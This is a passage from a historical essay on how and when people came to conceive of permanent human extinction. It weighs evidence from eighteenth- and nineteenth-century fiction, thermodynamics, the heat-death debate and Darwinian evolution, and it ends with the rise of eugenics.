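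Cuvier's evidence that animal species had died out was the most secure piece of science in the whole period. It gave a precedent for the extinction of a species, and his belief that great catastrophes had wiped the animals out suggested a cause. But it did not establish whether humans could die out too, and a well-informed reader could still think they could not. In the 1830s the theologian Edward Nares was delighted to announce that "Here then is no extinction for us", in a book on geology and scripture that Moynihan quotes.

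Sade evidently imagined human extinction without needing a fossil record. In *La philosophie dans le boudoir* (1795), published the year before Cuvier's paper on elephants, he described the total extinction of humanity and remarked that people's stupid pride would then have to admit that "nothing in Nature had changed".

Sade, like d'Holbach, was attacking the vanity of a species that believes the universe exists for its sake. D'Holbach had mocked man for calling himself king of the universe, and in 1836 the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi wrote in much the same spirit that the Earth would not feel anything was missing if humans disappeared. All three used extinction to humble humanity, and none of them was trying to save it. But Sade arguably anticipated one part of the modern idea. He recommended that humanity cease to exist, and so treated extinction as something people might choose. Moynihan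 calls him the first advocate of voluntary human extinction.

### Last men, 1805 to 1844

The fiction of the early nineteenth century is useful for dating because it shows what authors could expect ordinary readers to follow.

Moynihan lists Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *Le Dernier Homme* (1805) as the first fiction about the last man. In the story, the soil and the human race have both become barren, but the end of the species allows the resurrection of the dead. The book is a religious apocalypse that includes an unusual amount of natural history.

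In Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), humanity dies out and nobody is resurrected. The poet dreams that "The bright sun was extinguish'd", people burn their houses for light, and at the end the Earth is "treeless, manless, lifeless". Byron wrote it in Switzerland in a summer when dust from the eruption of Mount Tambora, in Indonesia, had darkened the sky and ruined harvests around the world. A rumour predicted that the world would end on 18 July. According to The Conversation, a newspaper article that year listed several ways humanity might die, including a frozen planet, rising oceans and a universal fire, and concluded: "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" The writer was plainly joking, but the joke relied on readers having heard of such theories. Buffon's theory that the Earth would freeze was also still in circulation. BRANCH notes that Percy Bysshe Shelley, who was staying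 with Byron's circle that summer, called Buffon's freezing Earth "the great Winter".

Byron's "Darkness" fits the century in which Torres places the idea of permanent extinction, but it doesn't fit the explanation that the idea came from physics. The poem, written for the general public, described a lifeless Earth under a burnt-out sun more than thirty years before physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics.

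Mary Shelley, who was there with them, wrote two novels that touch on human extinction. In *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills almost everyone while the animals and plants carry on, and Moynihan considers this the first proper depiction of a world that continues without us. Near the end, however, the narrator wonders whether a surviving couple somewhere he will never reach might have children and repopulate the Earth. Byron, Mary Shelley and the poet Thomas Campbell started a fashion for "last man" books, and an enormous number followed during the century, according to Times Higher Education's discussion of a study by the critic Fiona Stafford.

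Shelley's earlier novel *Frankenstein* (1818) matters more for dating existential risk thought than Moynihan allows. Frankenstein agrees to make a mate for the creature he has brought to life, but tears the second creature apart when he realises that the pair might breed and that their descendants could threaten the human species. The novel therefore already contains the idea that a human invention could cause extinction. Moynihan mentions the danger in passing, but credits the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, writing some two decades later, as the first author to propose that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology.

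Odoevsky's story "The Last Suicide" (1844) goes further by imagining omnicide, in which all of humanity is both killer and victim. The population grows until the Earth can't feed it, civilisation collapses, and the survivors decide together to blow themselves up. More writers took up the idea of omnicide only after the First World War. The story is a reply to Thomas Malthus, who argued that population always tends to outgrow its food supply. Malthus wasn't worried about extinction, because he thought that famine and disease would cut the numbers back and that people would then multiply again. Odoevsky pushed the argument to an end that Malthus had rejected, so the story is partly a satire on economists. Elsewhere in his fiction, though, Odoevsky imagined technology protecting the species, with people controlling the climate and building huge machines to drive off comets.

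### How many expected humans to return?

Of the eleven authors in the table below, only Laplace is on record as expecting humanity to return after extinction, and even his case is uncertain. In his account civilisation "re-emerges" after a comet, but the people who rebuild it may be survivors, in which case humanity never went extinct. Shelley's narrator hopes for a similar recovery through survivors. In Grainville's story God raises the dead, but humans don't evolve a second time. D'Holbach expected different beings to follow us. Neither Buffon's theory nor Byron's lifeless Earth allows for anyone after us. The others don't address the question.

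That result counts against Moynihan's claim in The Conversation that in Denis Diderot's time the assumption that humans would return was "pretty much the only game in town". He gives good examples, but only of people who happened to comment on the matter. Diderot, a friend of d'Holbach, was asked at a dinner party in the 1760s whether humans would go extinct. He said yes, and added that after several million years the two-legged animal called man would develop again. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley had held similar views around 1700. Montesquieu and Sade don't mention a return, but this can't be counted for either side, since an author may leave it out because he takes it for granted or because he never thought of it.

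In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a theory in which the Earth is repeatedly ruined and renewed, but he left it unclear whether people would return after the next ruin. According to Moynihan, a shocked reviewer demanded to know whether the Earth would "be re-peopled with new inhabitants". Le Cat answered that the ground already held enough bones to interest whoever came next, "if there be any".

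The reviewer's shock supports Moynihan, because it shows that readers expected humans to return and noticed when an author didn't promise it. It also counts against Torres's claim that Christians of the time saw human extinction as a contradiction in terms, like a circle with corners. The reviewer understood what Le Cat might be suggesting and objected to it, whereas a contradiction would have been puzzling.

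### Torres's reply: little evidence and few believers

Torres acknowledges that people imagined global disasters before the 1850s. The Salon essay mentions floods, plagues, sunspots that blot out the sun and a collision with the Moon. It also retells an Edgar Allan Poe story in which a passing comet removes the nitrogen from the air and everything burns in the remaining oxygen. Torres argues that such scenarios had "little or no supporting evidence" and that few people took them seriously. On this view, the second law of thermodynamics was the first threat to humanity's existence that scientists found credible.

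This is mostly right as a claim about evidence. Nobody could say what would put out Byron's sun or move d'Holbach's Earth, and Montesquieu's figures were wrong. Olbers estimated how often comets hit Earth, but not what a hit would do to people. Buffon comes closest to an exception. He had an experiment, a calculation and a date, and his idea that a hot body cools slowly was sound physics as far as it went. But he presented his account as hypotheses for later scholars to examine, and he doubted his own timescale.

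The claim that few people believed in such disasters is less secure. Thousands of Parisians seem to have believed the comet scare of 1773, though for the wrong reasons and not for long. Buffon's *Époques de la nature* was one of his most widely read books in his lifetime, and Catherine the Great admired it. He opened it by assuring readers that a purely theoretical work could not harm the Bible. Some of the clergy complained, but nobody took action against him. People can read a book about a freezing Earth without believing it, however, and one fellow naturalist complained that it was an adventure story for maidservants.

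Even if Torres is right on both counts, the reply concerns only one of the six parts of the idea, a cause that scientists accept. Torres's own comparison with unicorns separates this from the question of whether people could conceive of extinction at all. The claim that permanent extinction "didn't make its debut" before the nineteenth century is about conceiving it, and Buffon's prediction that humanity will end for good counts against that claim even if his evidence was weak. The 1850s remain a good candidate for the date when scientists agreed on something that would cause permanent human extinction.

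In the table, "partly" means that there was some real evidence for the cause, or that people could delay the loss or had some power to avoid it. A dash means the author left the point open.

| Text | Conceivable | Permanent | Accepted cause | Human cause | Near | Preventable loss | Do humans return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montesquieu, 1721 | yes | – | no | yes, bad institutions | no, ten centuries | partly | – |
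| D'Holbach, 1770 | yes | – | no | no | – | no | new beings replace them |
| Lalande, 1773 | – | – | partly | no | no, though Parisians thought so | – | – |
| Buffon, 1778 | yes | yes, on Earth | partly | no | no, about 93,000 years | partly | no |
| Sade, 1795 | yes | – | no | yes, by choice | – | no, he denies that it is a loss | – |
| Laplace, 1796 | – | no | partly | no | no | – | civilisation does |
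| Cuvier, 1796–1800 | only for animals | – | partly | no | – | – | – |
| Grainville, 1805 | partly, as an apocalypse | no | no | – | no | no | God raises the dead |
| Byron, "Darkness", 1816 | yes | yes | no | no | – | no | no |
| Shelley, *Frankenstein*, 1818 | yes | – | no | yes | – | yes | – |
| Shelley, *The Last Man*, 1826 | yes | – | no | no | no | no | the narrator hopes so |
| Odoevsky, 1844 | yes | – | no | yes, omnicide | no | partly | – |

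## The case for the 1850s: thermodynamics and the decline of Christian belief

Torres attributes the belief in permanent extinction to two changes in the nineteenth century. Educated Europeans began to give up a religion that had ruled extinction out, and physicists discovered a law of nature that would bring it about. The Salon essay calls this combination a "double-whammy". The evidence for the physics part of this explanation is much better than the evidence for the religious part.

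### How Christianity ruled out extinction

Torres gives two reasons why Christians could not accept that humanity might die out. First, they believed every human being was immortal. If humanity is all the humans there are, then humanity must be immortal too. Second, they believed God's plan required people. In this world the wicked often prosper and the good often suffer, so God must put this right at the end of time, and he can't do that if nobody is there. In Torres's account, these beliefs shaped Western thought for about 1,500 years and ruled out even the temporary extinction that Xenophanes and the Stoics had accepted.

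The first argument shows that if souls are immortal there will always be persons, but not that there will always be living humans on Earth. A Christian could consistently believe that the last human will die, that the Earth will then be empty for a million years, and that God will then raise the dead. The second argument is stronger, because a species that died out before the Last Judgment might leave God's plan unfinished. But it rules out only an end that God has not arranged. Christians already expected the present Earth to end, and a physicist who worked out how could regard his work as adding detail to that belief.

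Torres holds that Christian belief declined in the nineteenth century, "especially among the educated classes", and cites Karl Marx, who called religion the opium of the people, and Friedrich Nietzsche, who declared that God was dead. Once people no longer believed that humanity had to survive, they could take seriously a scientific reason to think that it wouldn't.

### The second law of thermodynamics

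The first law of thermodynamics, which several scientists worked out in the 1840s, is that energy never appears or disappears but only changes form. The second law limits which changes can happen. Heat flows by itself only from hot bodies to cold ones, and an engine can turn heat into work only while it has something colder to pass heat to. Clausius stated a version of the second law in 1850, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, stated another in 1851.

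Clausius later defined a quantity, entropy, that keeps account of what these flows of heat use up. Kragh (2016), in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*, gives his formula for the change in a body's entropy:

ΔS = ∫ dQ / T

Here dQ is a small amount of heat entering the body, and T is the body's temperature measured from absolute zero. Suppose 1,200 joules of heat flow from a large body at 400 kelvins to a large body at 300 kelvins. The hotter body loses 1,200/400 = 3 units of entropy and the colder body gains 1,200/300 = 4, so the total rises by 1. An ideal engine running between the two bodies could have turned 300 of those joules into work and passed on only 900, leaving total entropy unchanged. Once the heat has flowed without an engine, all the energy still exists, but those 300 joules of work can never be recovered.

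When everything has reached the same temperature, no engine can run and nothing can live. This final state is the heat death.

In 1852, Kelvin published *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, a four-page paper on how mechanical energy goes to waste, for example through friction and the conduction of heat. He ended by concluding that within a finite time the Earth must become "unfit for the habitation of man as at present constituted", unless something happened that the known laws of nature make impossible. He didn't say how long people had, or mention the Sun in that sentence. But James (1982), in *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862*, shows that Kelvin had the Sun in mind, because he had written to a colleague a few months earlier that almost all the energy people can use comes from it.

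Hermann von Helmholtz told a general audience about the same conclusion in 1854, in a lecture at Königsberg, Kant's home town. If the universe is left to its physical processes, he explained in *On the Interaction of Natural Forces*, all its energy will end up as heat at one even temperature, and it will be "condemned to a state of eternal rest". Long before that, people, animals and plants would die when the Sun lost its heat. The human race must therefore endure the thought of its own death, as each person has to. (The English reprint mentions discoveries made after 1854, so some of the wording may be later.)

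Helmholtz then reassured his listeners that the climate had not noticeably cooled for thousands of years, since vines and olive trees still grew where they had in Homer's time. He thought the forces of air, water and volcanoes, which had already buried one series of living things after another, "more probably will bring about the last day of the human race" than the cooling of the Sun.

That remark counts against Torres's claim that scientists of the period had come to believe that natural disasters are always local. Helmholtz, one of the founders of the new physics, evidently did not think so, and he ranked the failing Sun as the less likely cause of our extinction.

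Clausius was more general. In an 1865 paper, *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie*, he summed up the two laws by saying that the energy of the universe is constant and its entropy tends toward a maximum. He did not discuss the Earth, the Sun or human beings in that passage. According to Kragh's *A Sense of Crisis* (2012), Clausius described the end state two years later as one of unchanging death, and pointed out that it contradicts the popular belief in a universe that runs in cycles.

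The irreversible rise of entropy is the most important part of the new physics for the history of permanent extinction. Xenophanes's mud could dry out and Lyell's iguanodons could come back because both men assumed that earlier conditions would return. If entropy can only rise, the world as a whole can never return to an earlier state.

### How long the Sun could last

Kelvin's "finite period" could have been a century or a billion years. To narrow it down, physicists had to find out what keeps the Sun hot.

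The German physician Robert Mayer used Claude Pouillet's measurement of the strength of sunlight, made in the 1830s, to test explanations of the Sun's heat. He calculated that if the Sun were simply a hot body cooling down, it should have lost about 9,000 degrees in 5,000 years, and that no chemical fuel could have kept it burning even that long. He suggested instead that meteors constantly fall into the Sun and heat it by their impact. Kelvin took up a similar theory in 1854 and, by Kragh's account, estimated that the Sun had been shining for about 32,000 years and was unlikely to last much more than another 300,000.

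So the first estimate from the new physics gave humanity only about three times as long as Buffon had. Kelvin abandoned it because astronomers found no sign of enough meteors, and adopted a version of Helmholtz's idea that the Sun's heat comes from gravity. Matter speeds up as it falls together, and when it collides its motion turns into heat. The Sun therefore produces heat for as long as it continues to shrink.

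The energy that a mass M releases in collapsing from a thin cloud to a ball of radius R is roughly GM²/R, where G is the constant of gravitation. With modern values for the Sun, that is

(6.7 × 10⁻¹¹) × (2.0 × 10³⁰)² / (7.0 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. Dividing the total energy by this rate gives 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years.

Helmholtz's formula includes a factor of 3/5, which is correct for a ball of even density and reduces the result to about 19 million years. His figures, which use Pouillet's lower value for sunlight, give about 23 million. In 1862 Kelvin settled on 20 million years' worth of heat, but thought 100 million possible because the Sun must be denser at its centre. These estimates left much less time for evolution than Darwin wanted.

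All these numbers measure how long the Sun could have been shining so far, but the same formula can be used to estimate how much longer it could shine. Shrinking from its present radius R to half of R would release another GM²/R of energy, as much as the whole collapse up to now. On this theory the Sun could shine at its present rate for some 20 or 30 million years more before its radius halved. Torres's summary, that scientists expected the end in tens of millions of years, is therefore fair.

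The theory was wrong, because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion and has billions of years left. Kelvin had allowed for sources of heat "now unknown to us". But Torres claims only that scientists accepted the cause at the time, and they did. Kragh reports that the contraction theory was standard for more than forty years, although it conflicted sharply with geologists' estimates of the Earth's age.

Buffon had no such support. He was also mistaken about where the danger lay, because he thought life depended on the Earth's internal heat. Helmholtz pointed out that this heat warms the surface by only a small fraction of a degree, and that nearly everything on Earth depends on the Sun. Scientists before the 1840s had no good way to investigate how long the Sun would last. Newton had wondered whether comets refuel it, and in the 1830s the astronomer John Herschel called the source of its heat a great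 mystery. In 1878 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb observed that the question had become scientific only when energy was found to be conserved. The evidence on the third of the idea's six parts, a cause that scientists accept, therefore favours Torres over anyone who would date the idea to Buffon.

### Wells, Russell and the dying Sun

According to Kragh, the dying Sun was a reality to the Victorian mind by the 1860s at the latest. His first literary example, Tennyson's "murmurs from the dying Sun", can't express the consequences of the second law, because Tennyson wrote it in 1849, before anyone had stated the law. Like Byron's "Darkness", it shows that poets could imagine that the Sun might go out without learning it from physicists. A better example is a poem of 1886 in which Tennyson appeals to "the new astronomy" and writes that "the sun himself will pass".

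In H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine* (1895), the traveller stops more than thirty million years in the future, about as long as the contraction theory allowed. The Sun is huge, red and dim, and the Earth keeps one face toward it because tidal friction has stopped its rotation. Helmholtz's lecture describes the same effect. *Children of the Sun* (Short, 2017), a student thesis on the British physics of energy, connects the scene with a late-Victorian preoccupation with heat death.

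Torres describes the future planet in Wells's *The Time Machine* as stripped of its biosphere, which is nearly right, though green slime on the rocks and one tentacled creature in the shallows survive. But humanity's descendants have evolved into two other species by the year 802,701, and the Sun doesn't kill humanity. The novel is therefore at least as good evidence for Harper's emphasis on Darwin as for Torres's emphasis on physics.

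The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a clearer case. In "A Free Man's Worship" (1903), he wrote that everything people have achieved is "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system", and that we must build our lives on "unyielding despair". Russell had no Christian faith, accepted the physics and expected the end to be permanent, which is the combination Torres describes.

Torres also borrows the phrase "universal death" for the heat death, but it comes from Russell's 1954 radio broadcast about hydrogen bombs. The difference matters because Russell reacted to the two dangers in opposite ways. He was trying to persuade people to prevent a nuclear war in the broadcast, whereas he said of the end of life on Earth, in his 1927 lecture *Why I Am Not a Christian*, that nobody really worries about what will happen millions of years from now.

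Georgie Newson has studied how people could combine such gloom about the universe with energetic politics. Her paper examines what Russell, Wells and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote between the two world wars, using Torres's term "existential mood" for a period's common understanding of humanity's vulnerability to extinction. Newson argues that their despair about the universe was consistent with their hope for society. All three came to a position she calls "pessimistic humanism", which holds that nature and human values are opposed and that this opposition makes humanity free, within limits, to set its own course. She contrasts this with transhumanism, which in her account treats human autonomy as limitless.

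If Newson is right, entropy changed these writers' views about value more than their views about what people should do. Her conclusion also makes Russell's view surprisingly similar to the one Moynihan attributes to Kant, that nature supplies no values and people have to make their own. But her conclusion concerns three famous men writing two or more generations after the 1850s.

### Is a certain end a risk?

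The heat death, as physicists described it, meets the first three parts of the idea of existential risk, since the end is conceivable, permanent and has an accepted cause. It fails the other three because humans don't cause it, it is not near, and, unlike a risk that people can reduce, it will happen whatever anyone does.

The heat death also fits Ord's definition badly. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's potential, whereas the heat death limits how much potential there is. If the Sun has 20 million years left and history so far has taken 6,000, as Helmholtz estimated, nearly all of human history is still to come, and a catastrophe next century would destroy almost all of it. This could have been a strong argument for protecting humanity from earlier dangers, but Helmholtz used the long time remaining to reassure people, and Moynihan judges that the heat death seemed too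 far off to be pressing.

A few people did treat the end of the Earth as a problem to solve. From the 1890s, as Moynihan reports, the Russian writers Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the planet, and in 1895 Tsiolkovsky imagined a shell around the Sun that would capture all its energy. Leaving the planet would help against a local disaster, and the shell would reduce wasted energy, but neither would prevent the eventual loss of usable energy that the second law implies.

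Torres could accept all this, and the Salon essay adds that there is "no need to panic". The essay is about when people came to believe that humanity would die out, not when they came to see extinction as a danger they should act on. The objection doesn't refute that narrower claim, but it does mean that the case for the 1850s applies to the idea of human extinction and not to the idea of existential risk.

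### Did the law apply to the whole universe?

Torres writes that people realised at once that the whole universe would sink into a lifeless equilibrium, but many physicists were less sure. According to Kragh's *Max Weinstein* (2019), a study of a German physicist and philosopher who wrote about the heat death, those who discussed the question in the late nineteenth century often assumed that the law of entropy applied only to a finite universe. Kragh adds that most astronomers thought the universe was probably infinite. Anyone who held both views had no reason to expect a universal heat death.

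Kelvin himself argued in 1862 that the universe would run down to a state of rest if it were finite, but that it is impossible to conceive of a limit to the matter in it. Deltete (2010), reviewing Kragh's book *Entropic Creation*, reports that many critics went further and thought it meaningless to apply thermodynamics to the universe as a whole. Most physicists and astronomers regarded the argument as metaphysics and left it largely to philosophers, theologians, social critics and amateurs.

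This barely weakens the forecast for the Earth, because the Sun is finite whether or not the universe is, and life here must end once the Sun's energy has gone. It does more to weaken the claim that extinction would be permanent. In an infinite universe that never runs down, other suns may go on forming, and with them other planets where something like us could appear. Fontenelle had used new stars to make the same argument. The accepted physics of the 1850s and 1860s therefore established that humanity would disappear from the Earth, as Buffon had already predicted on weaker evidence, but not that it would disappear "from the universe", in Torres's phrase.

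### Who believed in the heat death?

In the public debate over the heat death, which ran from about 1870 to 1910, Christians largely accepted the idea and unbelievers largely resisted it. Torres's account would lead one to expect the opposite.

Many Catholic thinkers in Germany defended the idea of heat death because it seemed to prove that God had created the world. They argued that if entropy always rises and the universe had existed for ever, entropy would have reached its maximum long ago. It hasn't, so they concluded that the universe had a beginning and therefore a creator. But the French physicist Pierre Duhem, a devout Catholic, held in 1905 that nobody was entitled to draw such conclusions from thermodynamics, according to the Vatican Observatory.

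Materialists and socialists opposed the heat death for the same reason that many Catholics welcomed it. According to *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (2012), they usually argued that some parts of the universe build up again while others run down, so the whole renews itself forever. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel, one of the best-known atheists in Germany, simply rejected the second law in an 1899 bestseller and declared the universe immortal.

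Even Torres's own examples of unbelief indicate that losing one's faith was not enough to make permanent extinction believable, which is also what Moynihan concluded from Lucretius. Nietzsche announced the death of God in a book that also introduces his idea that everything recurs eternally. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote in notes of the 1870s that matter would one day destroy the thinking mind on Earth, and must produce it again somewhere else at another time. Both men had given up Christianity but could still expect humanity, or something like it, to return, and so had gone back to the Greek idea that extinction is temporary.

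People could also accept that the human race would die out on Earth without losing their Christian belief. In a private note of 1851, a year before he published his forecast, Kelvin quoted Isaiah's words "The earth shall wax old". James takes this to mean Kelvin believed God had built a limit to human existence into the laws of physics. In the King James Bible, the verse adds that the people who live on the Earth will die too.

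Torres has a good answer here, because the same verse ends with the promise that God's salvation will last for ever. Kelvin reasoned in much the same way in 1862. He wrote that life could neither begin nor continue without a creator, so nothing that physics predicts about the Earth should make us gloomy about the destiny of its intelligent inhabitants. He accepted the physics but believed, because of his faith, that humanity would not end with life on Earth. The Catholics who defended the heat death also accepted an end to life on Earth, but presumably not the end of humanity in Torres's full sense. Religion was therefore still a barrier, though a different one from the one Torres describes. Believers could conceive of an Earth without people, but their religion kept them from thinking that this would be the end of humanity.

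Torres can also cite the unbelievers who resisted as support. Before the 1850s, people could simply assume that humanity would always return. Afterwards, they had to propose a process that reverses the rise of entropy, argue that the second law of thermodynamics doesn't apply to an infinite universe, or deny the law altogether, as Haeckel did. Moynihan's third premise, that from the eighteenth century people had to argue for plenitude, describes the same kind of change, but it is more clearly true of the 1870s.

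The timing is harder to defend. According to Torres, unbelief spread from the educated classes to the general public in the 1960s. Most people in the West were therefore still behind the religious barrier in the 1850s, and only a small minority can have shared that decade's "existential mood". Nietzsche declared God dead in 1882, thirty years after Kelvin's paper. Some educated people had lost their faith much earlier, however, including d'Holbach and Diderot, who were atheists in the 1760s.

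Torres can fairly reply that a history of ideas is mostly about the people who wrote them down, and that the essay allows "the next few decades" for news of the heat death to spread. But the full idea of permanent extinction required accepting the physics, applying it to the whole universe and expecting nothing from God, and very few people in the 1850s can have done all three. Helmholtz came close in 1854, when he told his audience that the human race must face its death, although he thought "new and more complete living forms" might take our place.

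## The case for evolution: Darwin, degeneration and eugenics

In 1854 Helmholtz thought that new forms of life might take humanity's place, but he couldn't explain where they would come from. Five years later Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* explained that new species descend from old ones and crowd out their less successful relatives. Harper writes that in the nineteenth-century English-speaking world "no single text did more to refashion thinking about human extinction".

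The claim covers only one language and one century, and it compares single texts. The second law of thermodynamics reached the public through many papers and lectures, so Harper could be right about the *Origin* even if physics as a whole mattered more. According to *Why We Started to Fear Extinction* (2024), a note on a conversation between Harper and John McWhorter, his history of the idea of human extinction starts before the *Origin*, when naturalists identified mammoth fossils in the late eighteenth century. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024) also credits new theories about fossils and rocks with a burst of talk about extinction in early nineteenth-century England.

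Harper argues that Darwin changed how British writers imagined catastrophe. In Haverford College's profile *Tyler Harper '14*, he explains that writers around 1800 imagined absolute catastrophes that nobody could avoid. After Darwin, later writers imagined a danger that people might prepare for through politics, science and technology.

Harper argues that Darwin made extinction "boring". If species disappear through small changes that add up over a very long time, a species that understood the process could foresee its own end and plan against it. Only humans can do that. Many of Darwin's followers therefore accepted that humans are animals and can die out, but concluded that they were still special. Wells makes the same point in *The Human Adventure*, where he writes that other creatures "submit themselves passively to extinction" and only man looks ahead and "seeks weapons to defend himself".

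### What Darwin wrote about extinction

The *Origin* supports the first half of this account. Darwin argued that species usually become rare before they disappear. He compared marvelling at the extinction of a species known to be rare to suspecting violence when a man known to be ill dies. He also explained, about three decades before Dollo, why a lost species never returns, even if the conditions that suited it do. Any species that evolved to take its place would inherit different features from different ancestors, so Lyell's iguanodons could not come back.

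Lyell had described extinction as gradual before Darwin did, arguing in the 1830s that species die out one at a time as their surroundings change. According to Moynihan's timeline, scientists were already turning against catastrophic explanations in that decade. Darwin added the argument that extinction is permanent and emphasized competition, especially between close relatives.

The second half of Harper's account is weaker, because a gradual danger isn't necessarily easier to foresee than a sudden one. Lalande could calculate the odds of a comet in 1773, but nobody in 1859 could have measured whether the human species was in decline. Even before Darwin, people were thinking about how to prevent extinction. Hear This Idea quotes Byron, whose generation supposedly saw only unavoidable catastrophes, wondering whether people would one day use steam to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

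Darwin also left it to others to apply the argument to humanity as a whole. The *Origin* barely mentions humans, and near the end it predicts a long and "secure future" for life on Earth. When he did discuss human extinction, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), he meant the disappearance of particular peoples. He foresaw the decline and extinction of dark-skinned peoples and expected Europeans to replace them. *Darwin's Heresy* (2018) describes this decline and extinction as inevitable in his account.

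Human extinction did trouble Darwin, but for the reason Torres would predict. He wrote in his autobiography that he believed people would become far more perfect than they are now. He therefore found it "an intolerable thought" that they would all perish when the Sun grew too cold for life, as he had learned from physicists that it would.

### Neanderthals, crabs and octopuses

In 1863 the geologist William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany came from an extinct species of our own genus, *Homo*. Moynihan's timeline lists the Neanderthals as the first such species that scientists recognised. Their extinction is a much closer precedent for our own than that of the mammoths. But King thought the Neanderthals barely human and doubted that their thoughts had ever risen above those of an animal, so he gave readers little reason to see their own future in the species. Other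 anatomists argued for decades that the bones belonged to a diseased modern man. King's proposal matters more for what later scientists could conclude from it than for what people believed in 1863.

Wells, who had studied biology under Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley, applied the lessons of the fossil record to humanity. In 1893, according to Telltale Books' *On Extinction*, he published a short article on how species die out and what it must be like to know it is happening. A year later, in *The Extinction Of Man*, he asked why humans should be an exception. He claimed that the fossils never show a dominant species succeeded by its own descendants. In his account, some rare and unimportant animal takes over instead, and the dominant species dies out along with most of its relatives.

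Wells suggests four possible successors or killers. Land crabs might grow to six feet. A large octopus might acquire a taste for people by eating shipwreck victims, then come up the beaches to hunt holidaymakers. The migratory ants of Central Africa might spread without limit if European settlers killed off the animals that eat them. A new plague might kill "the entire hundred" per cent of people, where earlier ones had killed ten or thirty. Wells thinks the end could be near, since "the coming terror may be crouching for its spring". Humans would unintentionally help cause the ant disaster, and he thinks they may already be unintentionally breeding the plague.

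Wells's inference from the fossils is not strong. The great reptiles were dominant for well over a hundred million years, so even if every dominant group eventually falls, the record gives no reason to expect humans to fall soon. The essay also fits Harper's account badly, because Wells's dominant animals vanish suddenly at the height of their power rather than declining slowly enough for a clever species to notice in time. Nor does Wells offer a plan. He sees no way to thin out an intelligent animal that breeds in the sea, and finds it hard to imagine what would stop the ants.

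Wells ends the essay by complaining that if a writer put this "sober probability" into a story, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. He was probably exaggerating, but the complaint would have made no sense if educated readers had already taken the lesson from Darwin that Harper describes. They were used to extinction in other species, though. *The Cultural Life of Extinction*, a thesis on the Victorian period, finds fears in the popular press about losing common animals and concern about maintaining the numbers of birds and game.

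### The crime Sidgwick had in mind

Hear This Idea reports that Sidgwick thought failing to prevent human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime. His remark in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) is narrower, and he makes it while discussing another subject.

Sidgwick asks whether a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, may ever break a rule that he wants other people to keep. Kant's principle seems to forbid it, because a right action must be one that the agent could want everyone to perform in similar circumstances. Sidgwick replies that the circumstances can include the belief that few people will copy the action. His example is celibacy. For a utilitarian, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children, so Kant's principle would make every celibate a criminal without this qualification. People ordinarily see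 nothing wrong with celibacy, because they don't fear that too few people will have children.

Sidgwick thus chose the example because human extinction was not a worry. The passage doesn't mention evolution, comets or the Sun, so it isn't evidence of Darwin's influence. It also concerns people who choose to end the species, as Sade had recommended, not people who fail to stop a natural disaster. A utilitarian would presumably condemn both, but Sidgwick condemns only the first.

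The remark is still the clearest statement so far of the sixth part of the idea, a preventable loss that goes beyond the deaths of those alive at the time. Refusing to have children kills nobody. The last generation might have a miserable old age, but that could hardly make the refusal worse than every possible massacre, so most of the crime must lie in the lost happiness of people who would never exist. Sidgwick makes this judgement conditional on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals, who would go on living without us. Later summaries tend to drop that condition. The judgement also assumes that human lives contain more happiness than suffering, which a pessimist would question.

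### Extinction or degeneration?

Moynihan's view of the *Origin*'s effect is almost the opposite of Harper's. He writes in his timeline that early evolutionary theory encouraged confidence in human adaptability and steady improvement, and that after 1859 "Fears of extinction are eclipsed by fears of degeneration." Biologists knew that evolution can simplify an animal, as when parasites lose limbs or eyes they no longer need. The fear of degeneration was that comfort and safety would do the same to people, so that our descendants would survive, but in a worse form.

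Evolution also offered a new form of the old reassurance. Darwin had shown that a lost species never returns, but many people who accepted this could still expect a replacement nearly as good. According to Hear This Idea, they could argue that intelligence is so useful that another species, such as another primate or perhaps an octopus, will evolve it once humans are gone. In Moynihan's timeline, belief that something like us would evolve again was still strong in 1918. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould was still arguing against such hopes in 1989, when he wrote that *Homo sapiens* is "an entity, not a tendency".

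Moynihan is probably right about what most Victorian readers felt. Darwin expected improvement, and Wells's imaginary reviewers found extinction absurd. But the fears of degeneration and extinction were less separate than the timeline suggests. In Wells's *The Time Machine*, as *Man of the Year Million* points out, the two processes advance together. In a scene in the serial but not in the finished novel, the Eloi, one of the two species descended from humans, have become scurrying vermin.

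Degeneration could also be an existential catastrophe in itself, because a species that permanently lost its intelligence would lose most of its potential even if it survived for millions of years. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less gifted people have more children, among possible existential risks, although he expects genetic engineering to make them irrelevant. If Moynihan is right about the Victorians, they stopped worrying about one existential risk and started worrying about another. That would make Darwin more important to the history of existential risk than Moynihan allows, though less important to the history of human extinction.

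### Eugenics as a rescue plan

The fear of degeneration soon led to a political programme. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by selective breeding. Eugenicists broadly argued that natural selection keeps a species fit by removing its weaker members, but that civilisation protects such people, who then have more children than everyone else. The inherited quality of the population would therefore fall with each generation, until people could no longer keep civilisation going. They proposed replacing natural selection with deliberate selection, encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others.

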